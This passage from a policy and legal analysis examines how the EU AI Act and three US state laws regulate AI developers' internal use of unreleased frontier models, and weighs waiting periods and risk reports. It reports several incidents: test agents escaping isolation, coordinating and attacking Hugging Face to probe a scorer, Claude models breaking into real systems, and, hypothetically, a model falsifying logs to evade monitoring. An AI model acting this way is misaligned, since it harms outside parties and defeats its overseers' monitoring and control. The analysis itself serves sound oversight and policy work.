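Pistillo relies on Recital 97 to argue that the Act covers the model itself. A frontier model cannot do much research without software, computing power and permission to read and change files, and a developer that provides these has built the model into a system. Under Recital 97, when a company integrates its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". The duties on models would then apply even if no customer had ever used the model. Kwon and Casper also read the Act as covering general-purpose models once developers integrate them into systems.

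Pistillo adds that reading the Act to exclude internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them would be strange, because the Act would then regulate a company's internal use of a narrow, weaker model but not of its most capable one. He concedes that the drafters may have wanted lighter rules for general-purpose models. An earlier commentary by Van Eecke and Regenhardt describes the duties on those models as a "light" version of the duties on systems.

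Pistillo also considers a broader argument that does not rely on Recital 97. The Commission's guide to product law describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context, and the EU's deforestation regulation includes use in a trader's own business. If the AI Act were read the same way, giving a model to employees could itself count as placing it on the market. Pistillo accepts that this would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service, and finds the argument from Recital 97 more persuasive.

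### The case for leaving internal models out

The simplest objection comes from Article 2(1)(a), which covers providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but mentions only placing on the market for models. If a company's own use of a model were meant to bring the model within the Act, the article could have included putting models into service as well.

Article 3(63) appears to support this objection, since it excludes models that companies use for research before placing them on the market. Pistillo replies that the exclusion ends once the company integrates the model into a working system, because integration counts as placing it on the market. Article 3(63) does not settle this, because it does not specify whether internal integration counts as placing a model on the market. Recital 97 describes the exclusion more narrowly, as covering models used for the "sole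 purpose" of research, development and prototyping. A model that drafts contracts for the legal department before its release would not meet that description.

Another sentence in Recital 97 is a more serious problem for Pistillo's argument. Under it, the duties on models should "in any case" not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for supplying a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this sentence only in a footnote, but the words "in any case" suggest that it limits the rest of the recital, including the sentence about integration that he relies on.

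Pistillo's answer to Recital 109 also weakens his own argument. If a recital cannot depart from an article, Recital 97 may not be able to make internal use count as market supply, because Article 3(10) defines supply by reference to the EU market. He can reply that recitals may still clarify an uncertain term, and "supply" is uncertain. But a court that used Recital 97 to interpret "supply" would have trouble ignoring that recital's own limit for internal processes.

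The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) take a middle position. Their examples of placing a model on the market include offering it through an API and uploading it to a public repository. The last example is using a model for internal processes, but only if those processes are essential to what the company supplies to others or affect the rights of people in the EU. Pistillo cites this example to support the broad reading of "placing on the market", but quotes only the words "internal processes" and leaves out the conditions.

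The guidelines leave some doubt because they also repeat the sentence about a company integrating its own model into its own system. If a developer builds an internal system that summarises meetings, that sentence suggests that the duties on models apply, while the example about internal processes suggests that they do not. The second reading is more convincing because the example deals specifically with internal use and follows the limit in Recital 97. On that reading, a developer's internal use can trigger the duties on models only if it is essential to what the developer supplies or affects people's rights.

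The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. EU legislators could have written a clearer rule when they amended the Act in July 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed other parts of Article 2 and left the provisions on research and internal use as they were.

### Which research is scientific

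Even if the Act covers internal use, a developer can still try to show that its model serves only science. The Act defines neither scientific nor product-oriented research. Michèle Finck examines the exemptions in *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption* (2025). According to the University of Tübingen, where she is a law professor, she finds them ambiguous and hard to apply, leaves open whether they will provide the safe space for research that legislators intended, and calls for clearer guidance. Kostov (2026) observes that even a complete exemption for science can seem to protect it too little, because the "sole purpose" wording separates it from research aimed at a product.

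Pistillo looks for a definition in REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research means experiments or analysis under controlled conditions using less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product and process research is scientific work related to developing a product or further developing a substance, and it can take place in a pilot plant or at full production scale. A chemist who studies how a few grams of a solvent behave is doing scientific research, while an engineer who tests a cheaper way to make the solvent in a factory is doing product and process research.

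Pistillo draws two tests from this comparison, the scale of the work and its purpose. Models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave could pass both, as could small models built to study how neural networks compute. One of his examples is an OpenAI experiment that forced most of a small model's weights to zero, which made its internal calculations easier to understand. The model's design resembled that of GPT-2, a long-outdated system, so nobody was likely to sell it. He treats efforts to use processors more efficiently, or to patch weaknesses in current systems, as product research.

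The test of scale fits AI poorly. One tonne is a useful limit for chemicals because a larger quantity can usually reach more people and more of the environment. A model can't be measured by quantity in the same way, and a thief needs only one copy. If regulators measured scale by computing power, they would treat a small model with internet access as scientific research and a very large model on an isolated machine as product development. Some safety research also needs large models, as *Sleeper Agents* showed.

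Pistillo himself points out that scientific research can be done on a very large scale. The paper announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson had about 3,000 authors and relied on a vast particle accelerator. The EU's data protection law, which he says Finck uses as a comparison, sets no limit on scale and describes scientific research broadly enough to include applied and privately funded work. Under that approach, much of what happens inside an AI company could count as science.

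Purpose is not a clear test either. A team might discover a new way for models to learn, publish it as science, and see its own company use it in the next product. Nobody could have known at the start whether the project would remain purely scientific. A company could also assign every early project to a scientific team and reclassify only those that succeed.

The requirement of controlled conditions is more useful than either test. The European Chemicals Agency interprets it as requiring procedures that minimise or control people's exposure to the substance. An AI regulator could ask how well a developer contains its model, which is easier to check than the researchers' purpose. But the AI Act does not refer to REACH, and Pistillo treats the comparison only as a starting point.

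### Scientists who publish their models

The exemption is less certain for universities once they share their work. Wernick and Meding (2025) warn in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* that publishing a model may end the protection researchers expect. Hacker and colleagues, whom Pistillo cites, similarly argued in 2023 that a public release probably does not have scientific research as its sole purpose, because anyone can then use the model for any purpose.

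A university could reply that an occasional free upload is not a commercial activity. The Commission's guide to product law leaves this to be decided case by case, using factors such as how regularly an organisation supplies products and what it intends. This uncertainty is awkward because openness is one of the main reasons for regulating research lightly, yet a laboratory that keeps its model private has a firmer claim to the exemption than one that lets other scientists check it.

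The Act separately frees providers of open-source models from some paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk, but a research-only licence doesn't qualify because the European Commission does not consider it open source. The Commission kept many academic models out of the rules by raising the amount of training computation at which it normally considers a model general-purpose. It did so after finding that several models below the new level came from non-commercial groups that had trained them only for research.

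The 2026 amendment contains a narrower exemption. It prohibits AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, but one of its recitals allows for legitimate testing of whether a system complies with the ban, where national law provides a defence. Testers have to show that they were running a particular kind of test, not that science is their only purpose, and the kind of test is much easier to check.

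### Duties that begin before release

If a developer releases a model in the EU, the Act also covers work on the model from well before the release. The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pretraining run and includes everything the developer later does to the model, both before and after it reaches the market. Checkpoints and "helpful-only" copies therefore count as versions of one model. The developer must assess and reduce the systemic risks throughout the lifecycle, including before important decisions.

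The developer must also estimate how much computation training will use before pretraining starts. If the estimate exceeds the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, so the Commission can learn about a very large model before it has been trained.

This is hard to square with Article 2(8), which exempts development before a model reaches the market. The two could be reconciled if the early duties apply only to a model that the developer will eventually supply in the EU. But when training begins, a company may not have decided whether it will supply the model there. If it expects to keep the model to itself, it can argue that it is not yet a provider and need not notify anyone. If it later changes its mind, it will have missed the time when the early assessments would have been most useful.

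The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. As Pistillo explains, companies that sign its safety chapter agree to continue developing, supplying or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The code defines use to include the company's own use. It also lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, so signatories must examine whether a covered model could help build its successors.

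The code does less to inform outsiders before a model's release. Kwon and Casper found that a developer must provide a detailed Model Report only when it places a model on the market. Until then, the main document is a general safety framework, which describes the company's procedures rather than the particular model. The duty to report serious incidents applies throughout the model's life. But the company decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new assessment, and an internal model can change every week.

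### An unreleased model in Paris

Suppose an American developer with an office in Paris has trained a model, A, in California and does not plan to release it. Its Paris engineers connect A to the company's code and let it write training programs, produce data and launch experiments for a successor, B, which the company intends to sell.

With these tools attached, A is part of an AI system, and the Paris staff are using that system in the EU. The company has therefore probably put the system into service for its own use. The company might dispute this because A runs on American servers, and Pistillo accepts that the meaning of "in the Union" is unclear. The Paris office would probably still count as a deployer, since Article 2(1)(b) depends on where the user is.

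The exemption for science does not apply, because the company is building a product. Article 2(8) exempts the company's work on B until it releases B or starts using it. It also exempted the work on A, but only until the Paris engineers started using A. An engineer can therefore use A, which the Act covers, to do exempt development work on B.

It is less clear whether the duties on models apply to A. Pistillo would say they do, because the company has integrated A into a working system. Under the Commission's guidelines, they would apply only if A were essential for providing a product or service, or affected people's rights. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI had generated about 90% of the company's internal code. A developer that depended on A to that extent would struggle to call it inessential, but could still argue that A helps to create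 a future product and that no current customer needs it. If A produced training data from customers' private conversations, it might affect their rights, which would be enough for the duties to apply.

Whether the duties apply also depends on how the company made A. If A is a further-trained version of a model that the company already sells in Europe, the Commission would regard the two as the same model, and the duties would already apply. If A came from a new pretraining run, the question remains open.

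| What the company does | Do the duties on models apply to A? |
|---|---|
| Trains and tests A in isolation, and nobody uses it for other work | Probably not, if the company never supplies A in the EU |
| Lets Paris staff use A to train B | Yes for Pistillo. On the Commission's reading, only if A is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights |
| Trains a copy of A to hide a fault, and studies it only to learn how such faults arise | Unclear. The copy serves only science, but A does not |
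| Lets only Californian staff use A, and sends the code it writes to Paris | Unclear. Article 2(1)(c) can cover the system but does not mention models |
| Sells access to A in the EU | Yes, and they reach back to the start of pretraining |

If the duties apply, the company must assess A's systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents, even though it will never sell A. If they don't apply, the company's duties as a model provider concern only B. The code requires the company's report on B to outline how it plans to develop B further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. The Commission might first learn of A from a brief mention in that report.

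## How US state laws define deployment

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier model law that explicitly regulates internal use, so developers there, unlike those in Europe, don't have to work out whether using their own models counts as putting them on the market. It can still be hard to tell when some duties begin, and regulators may not learn about a model until well after its developer has started relying on it.

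California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. Lawmakers then rewrote it to be much closer to California's law, and the governor signed the new version on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed on 6 July with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers.

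All three laws cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 basic calculations. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York originally defined large developers by computation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment switched to revenue and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

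### Who gets the model, and why

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer deploys a frontier model by making it available "to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition excludes access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same words. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* differs only in its exclusion, which covers "researching, developing, or evaluating" the model.

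A company's own staff are not third parties, so internal use is not deployment in any of the three states. METR's pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 would not normally count either, because METR was evaluating the model. Microsoft's Bing preview, which ran on an early GPT-4, probably would have counted if these laws had existed and covered the model. OpenAI would then have had to publish a report weeks before it announced GPT-4.

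The exclusion depends on the purpose of use, but it is looser than the EU's "sole purpose" test because an outside tester can have secondary reasons for using the model. A developer might try to exploit this by opening a model to thousands of "beta testers" who mainly use it for their own work, but a court could look at what they did with the model and conclude that evaluation was not the main purpose. None of the laws requires testers to isolate the model, so ARC's TaskRabbit test would have fallen within the exclusion.

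The extra word in the Illinois law matters for academics. A university team that studies how a model works internally may be neither developing nor evaluating it, so a developer that gives the team access might be deploying the model in California and New York, but not in Illinois. A chemist who uses the same model to design molecules is not researching the model itself, so giving the chemist access is deployment in all three states.

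The laws are less clear about sharing a model within a group of companies. They define an affiliate as a company under common control with the developer, but they use the term to add up revenue and do not specify whether an affiliate is a third party. If an AI laboratory lets its parent company's advertising division use an unreleased model, lawyers could argue either that this is internal use or that the laboratory has deployed the model.

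New York's law exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they do academic research on AI models, so a university that also sold access to a model would lose the exemption for that activity. California and Illinois have no equivalent, although this makes little difference while so few universities can afford a training run of this size. A public university in Illinois might argue that it is outside the law, because the law applies to a "person" and the definition of that word ends with "any other nongovernmental organization".

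### Duties before and after release

The main duty that deployment triggers is publishing a transparency report. By the time a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, it must publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer does not have to publish this report for a model it never deploys, so Anthropic would not need to publish one for Model 2 if only its own staff used the model.

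The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing certain things, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The risk can come from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so a model can pose a catastrophic risk without leaving the company.

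Large developers must therefore manage these risks before release too. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes how it handles catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The company must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

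Every frontier developer, large or small, must report critical safety incidents, including those involving unreleased models. The states' reporting forms must cover whether an incident involved internal use.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but the framework and audits start in 2028 |
| Report when deploying a model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with machine-readable summaries |
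| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another schedule that the regulator accepts | The same as New York |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration of large developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
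| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

Few incidents would meet the definition of "critical". Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, lawmakers had narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

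The only category that requires no harm covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. If a model broke into a hospital's computers during a test and copied patient records without hurting anyone, the developer might have nothing to report. GPT-4's lie to the TaskRabbit worker would not have counted either, because the model deceived an outsider.

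### The word "extensively"

None of the three laws defines extensive internal use. Kwon and Casper compared the California and New York laws in January 2026, before Illinois acted, and cite the missing definition as an example of unclear scope, the first of three gaps they identify. They point out that "extensive" could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, how closely they integrate it with other systems, or how heavily the company relies on the model's work.

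Measuring use by headcount can give the opposite result from measuring it by volume. Ten researchers might run thousands of copies of a model day and night to design its successor, while 2,000 engineers each ask it a question or two a week. By headcount, the engineers' use is more extensive, even though the researchers' use is greater in volume and probably more dangerous.

The uncertainty about "extensively" affects only the review of assessments and safeguards. The framework must cover the risks of all internal use, and the quarterly summaries are not limited to extensive use either. However, the laws largely let the developer decide what the framework contains. They set no minimum for when a model must be assessed, so a company could promise to assess each model before anyone uses it, or only once half its staff do.

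*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends this general approach. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. A legal limit of 100 users, for example, could become meaningless within a year. That is a reason to let developers choose their own threshold, but they should still have to state it clearly. A state could require each company to define "extensively" in its framework, and outsiders could compare the definitions because the frameworks are public, apart from permitted redactions.

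New York's regulator could probably do this itself, since it can issue rules to implement the RAISE Act. California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, to the definitions of a frontier model and the two classes of developer. This requirement does not cover "deploy" or extensive use.

### Three months inside one company

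Suppose a large developer in San Francisco, with engineers in New York and Chicago, finishes training a model in early 2028, when all three laws are fully in force. It sends its summaries at the end of each calendar quarter. Over three months, it expands access to the model from ten researchers to all 2,000 of its engineers.

| Date in 2028 | What the company does | What the laws require |
|---|---|---|
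| 1 March | Gives the model to ten researchers in San Francisco | Secure the weights and manage the risks of internal use, as the framework describes |
| 3 April | Adds 200 engineers, some of them in New York | Possibly a review, if this is "extensive" use |
| 31 May | Gives the model to all 2,000 engineers | A review by now, on almost any reading |
| 12 June | Lets outside evaluators test the model | No transparency report, because evaluation is not deployment |
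| 30 June | Sends its quarterly summary | Include any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| 10 July | Sells access to the model | Publish a transparency report |

The laws of California and Illinois cover the model from the first day of internal use. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. If the New York office did not help build the model, the law probably starts to apply on 3 April, though the company could argue that a model running on servers in another state is not "operating" in New York.

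There may be no single day on which the company decides to use the model extensively. One team leader might ask for access, then another, until most of the company depends on the model. A company that wanted to comply could avoid this problem by holding the review before 1 March.

The date the states learn about the model depends on when the company assesses it. If the company assesses it before giving it to the ten researchers, the 31 March summary will include the results. If the company waits until use is clearly extensive, the states will not get the results until 30 June, a month after the last engineers got access. Even then, the law does not require the summary to state how many people use the model or what they use it for.

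An incident could alert the states sooner. Suppose the company discovers on 20 April that the model has been falsifying its activity logs to evade the company's monitoring, in a way that greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe. The company would have to tell New York and Illinois by 23 April, but would have until 5 May to tell California.

### Fixed checks on a changing model

The second gap Kwon and Casper identify is that regulators check at fixed times while internal models keep changing. A company has reasons to keep each version of a model it sells stable, because customers build products on it, but its engineers can train an internal model further every day, give it new tools, and make separate copies for different jobs. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily in February. By March its abilities may be quite different, although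 no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure.

The laws do not set a standard for when a model has been "substantially modified", so each company decides for itself and must explain in its framework when it considers this to be the case. A company must also publish and justify any "material modification" to its framework within 30 days, but DLA Piper (2025) notes that California's law does not define that term either.

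Three months is also a long time compared with how long companies keep some models to themselves. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. A model's entire period of internal-only use could fall between two quarterly summaries. The guide instead recommends that whenever developers deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, they write a risk report arguing that it is safe to use.

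### What regulators can see

The third gap is that regulators often cannot tell which internal models exist. If only a company's staff use a model, the customers, journalists and competitors who would notice a model on sale may never learn that it exists.

This would badly weaken the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the federal bill that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. As Kwon and Casper explain, the bill covers anyone who develops advanced AI "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", which could include a company that builds a model only to automate its own research. Developers it covers would have to take part in a federal evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The bill also directs evaluators to look for scheming and loss of control, risks that are particularly relevant to powerful models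 inside a company.

But the bill enforces this duty only by prohibiting deployment, which it defines as releasing a system or providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer". A company that never released its model would therefore face no penalty for refusing. Officials would also have to know that the bill covered a company before they could request anything from it. Kwon and Casper conclude that a developer could break the law for years without detection unless an employee reported it or the company eventually released the model. Congress could fix the first problem by directly penalizing companies that refuse to take part.

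The registration rules in New York and Illinois help with the second problem. No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state without filing a statement. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, a small cost for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The statement lists the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, but need not include its models.

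Even when a state knows about a model, it receives summaries rather than test results. Kwon and Casper found nothing in the California or New York laws that provides an independent way to check these summaries. California protects employees responsible for managing critical risks if they report a serious danger or a violation. The Illinois law has an equivalent protection, but New York's does not.

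Illinois also goes further with its audits. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of its published documents. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor could discover that a company gave a model to all its engineers without the review its framework promised. But a company whose framework promised very little could pass the audit without doing much to reduce the risk.

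### The first year in California

Only California's law has been in force during 2026, and little is public about how it has worked in practice. The quarterly summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot request them to see how companies interpret internal use. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, but the law sets no civil penalty for smaller developers that fail to report an incident, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

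*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) points out that how California applies its law will matter elsewhere. New York and Illinois copied much of the wording, and *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard. California may also change its approach. In November 2026 it announced proposals that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

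California's Office of Emergency Services must start producing annual reports on critical safety incidents on 1 January 2027. These will contain only anonymised totals, and the law does not require them to cover the quarterly summaries of internal use.

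## Internal use as a trigger for safety duties

The three state laws require large developers to manage the risks of internal use, but they mostly let each company decide what to do when its staff start using a new model. A stricter law could require developers to assess and secure a frontier model before using it internally. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going further and waiting two or three months before using a new model to help build its successors.

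The case for such a law depends on four claims: that models can do serious harm before release, that companies' internal models are more advanced than their public ones, that officials can tell internal use from development, and that the duty's benefits would outweigh its burdens.

### Harm before release

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. An agent is a model that works on a task by itself, usually with tools such as a code editor. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Roughly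 700 took part in the attack.

Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible and were looking for a way to pass anyway. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal answers. Agents joined in even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI on the investigation. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts and used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. They did not examine earlier incidents during training or a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The main facts are probably sound, but the attack was only part of what went wrong.

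Other developers' models have caused similar incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In a July test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, though the institute reported no resulting harm.

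All of these incidents happened during testing, which most laws treat as research and regulate lightly, so they are weaker evidence for a duty that begins with internal use. If a law had barred OpenAI's staff from using a new model for ordinary work, OpenAI could still have run the test that led to the attack. The British test would have been even further outside such a law, because the institute had not developed the model. The July attack also can't be blamed on unreleased models alone, since OpenAI was running GPT-5.6 Sol alongside a model it describes as internal. The incidents do support a duty to contain models and report incidents, starting with the first test in which a model has tools.

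The best public evidence on ordinary internal use is probably the case of Claude Mythos Preview. According to IST, its most concerning behaviour emerged only after Anthropic's 24-hour review, when staff were already using it. Staff may also give a model access that a well-designed test would withhold, such as permission to change the company's code or start a training run.

### How far ahead internal models are

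Safety duties that begin at release can come too late when a company's staff have models that the public doesn't. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview at least six weeks before the company announced it, and the public may never get Model 2. With the same access as staff, outsiders would find many of the faults themselves.

Six weeks matters more when models are improving quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Researchers spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, computing use, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration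 to help from AI.

At twice the pace, a six-week lag contains as much progress as a twelve-week lag did before. But estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how researchers analyse the benchmarks, so a six-week lag could equal about seven to seventeen weeks at the earlier pace. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when they include other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent harder research.

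The lag between internal use and public release may also grow. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, points out that a public release takes a lot of work that internal use does not. The company has to build safeguards and user interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners, deal with legal questions, and train the model for tasks its own researchers don't need, such as designing slides. Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, also expects companies to fear a political backlash if each release threatens more jobs. A company that believes it is close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may decide that getting there first is worth more than selling its current model.

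This is an argument about incentives, and companies still have strong reasons to release models, including revenue and competition. Recent evidence from Anthropic is mixed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company recently paused general releases of new frontier models, which would widen the gap if staff kept using them. But the company had also delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model, which would narrow the gap.

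### Coding agents and the training pipeline

A duty that begins with internal use needs a way to tell when development ends and use begins. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, annawang (2026) suggests one. The developer would send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a short fingerprint of its exact weights. For a fixed number of days afterwards, the company could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. Continuing to train the checkpoint's own weights would not count as use.

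Coding agents are a good test of this rule because they often work on the training pipeline, the chain of programs that prepares data, trains a model and scores the results. Suppose a company is training a model, N, and a coding agent running on an older model, M, rewrites part of the pipeline and makes training 10% faster. The company is using M and developing N. An auditor could confirm this from the access logs, because M needed permission to change the code.

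Now suppose the company switches the agent to an early checkpoint of N, so N is rewriting the program that trains it. The training is still development, but the rewriting is work the company would otherwise have given to an engineer or M. Under annawang's rule, the company is using N and should have waited.

Reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good answers, makes the distinction harder to draw. The company might train N on programming exercises taken from its own pipeline, and one of N's answers might improve that pipeline. If engineers score the answer and discard it, they are only training N, but if they add it to the pipeline, they have also used N for engineering work. An auditor would need to check what the company does with the answer, because the training run looks the same in both cases.

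Training data is the hardest case. A company can select model N's best answers and train N on them, which is arguably another step in developing N. But if it trains the next model on the same answers, it is using N's work to build N's successor. A rule could treat that second use as internal use of N, but the company would have to keep records of which model produced which data.

Anthropic has adopted a narrower restriction that depends on purpose. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not apply it to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). An agent that fixes a bug in the training pipeline might be doing such research, routine maintenance, or security work, and Anthropic decides which category applies.

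Amodei recognises the difficulty. In a passage quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he describes the use of AI to improve AI as a broad spectrum. It ranges from models writing code that filters data, which companies have used them to do for years, to a future model that might build its successor without human involvement or understanding. A waiting period is his attempt to draw a line between the two.

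The rule in annawang's post leaves less room for argument because it bans everything except safety testing. But it still depends on the purpose of the use, so a company could measure how much N speeds up its pipeline, call this a test of a dangerous ability, and keep the faster pipeline. Regulators could prevent this by requiring companies to keep the results of such tests out of their working code until the wait ends. With that requirement, and if companies log what their agents change, internal use is distinct enough from development to trigger safety duties.

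### What a duty would cost

Assessing a model before internal use would cost little compared with training it, even if the review took much longer than Anthropic's 24 hours. It also gives the developer a chance to find and fix faults before anyone relies on the model. If staff discover only after three weeks of use that the model inserts security holes into code, engineers may have to check everything that thousands of copies wrote in that time.

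A compulsory wait is a heavier burden, because the developer can't use its best model for the banned work. It also hinders safety research, since the newest model may be the best tool for finding faults in other models or in the company's defences. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious uses of AI. A total ban on using a new model would take that tool away from safety teams just as an equally capable rival model might be appearing.

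Both Anthropic's commitment and annawang's rule make some allowance for this. Anthropic's restriction covers only research on capabilities, so its safety teams can use a new model immediately. Under annawang's rule, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early in an emergency, for example if a model was already causing damage and the developer had trained a corrected version to counter it. Anthropic's exception helps safety research more, but it is easier to abuse, because a technique that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable.

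Another objection is that duties on internal use could widen the gap between public and internal models. A company that had already assessed a model for its staff would have to do more work to release it, and might decide to keep it internal. Outsiders would then know less about the most capable models than they do now.

Patel would deal with this by requiring that the public have access to a model for at least 90 days before it could help build its successor. The public version could have strong safeguards and could even refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign competitors could not use it for that purpose during the wait. By this standard, Anthropic could have used Claude Mythos for research on new models only once the public had Claude Fable, the more restricted version of the same model.

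One objection is that some models may be too dangerous to release. Patel responds that a company that cannot control a model well enough for public use should not trust it to build a more powerful one. If the company's monitors cannot catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon, they may also miss a group of agents corrupting the next model's training data.

That argument is persuasive for models that act against their developer's wishes, but less so for misuse. A company can vet its researchers, but a public model has to withstand anyone who keeps trying new prompts to get help making a weapon. A model could therefore be safe enough for a small research team and still unsafe for the public. Patel's condition would also mean that a company had to release models to stay competitive, which could push it to release one before its safeguards were ready.

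### Reports on internal models

Most proposals for internal models rely on assessment and disclosure rather than a fixed waiting period. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes that companies set rules on who can use an internal model and for what, create an internal oversight board, and disclose selected information to governments. These measures would make somebody responsible for each decision to use a model, but the board would still belong to the company whose models it reviewed.

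The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommends risk reports that would each describe a particular model when its internal use begins. The quarterly summaries under the state laws may not do this. A report would be useful only if its argument for the model's safety was sound and someone could check it.

Anthropic already publishes risk reports, and outside reviews of them show how much checking matters. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk from AI that automates research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR considered the survey weak evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, the wording of its questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers. METR also criticised the argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed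 up research substantially before automating all of it.

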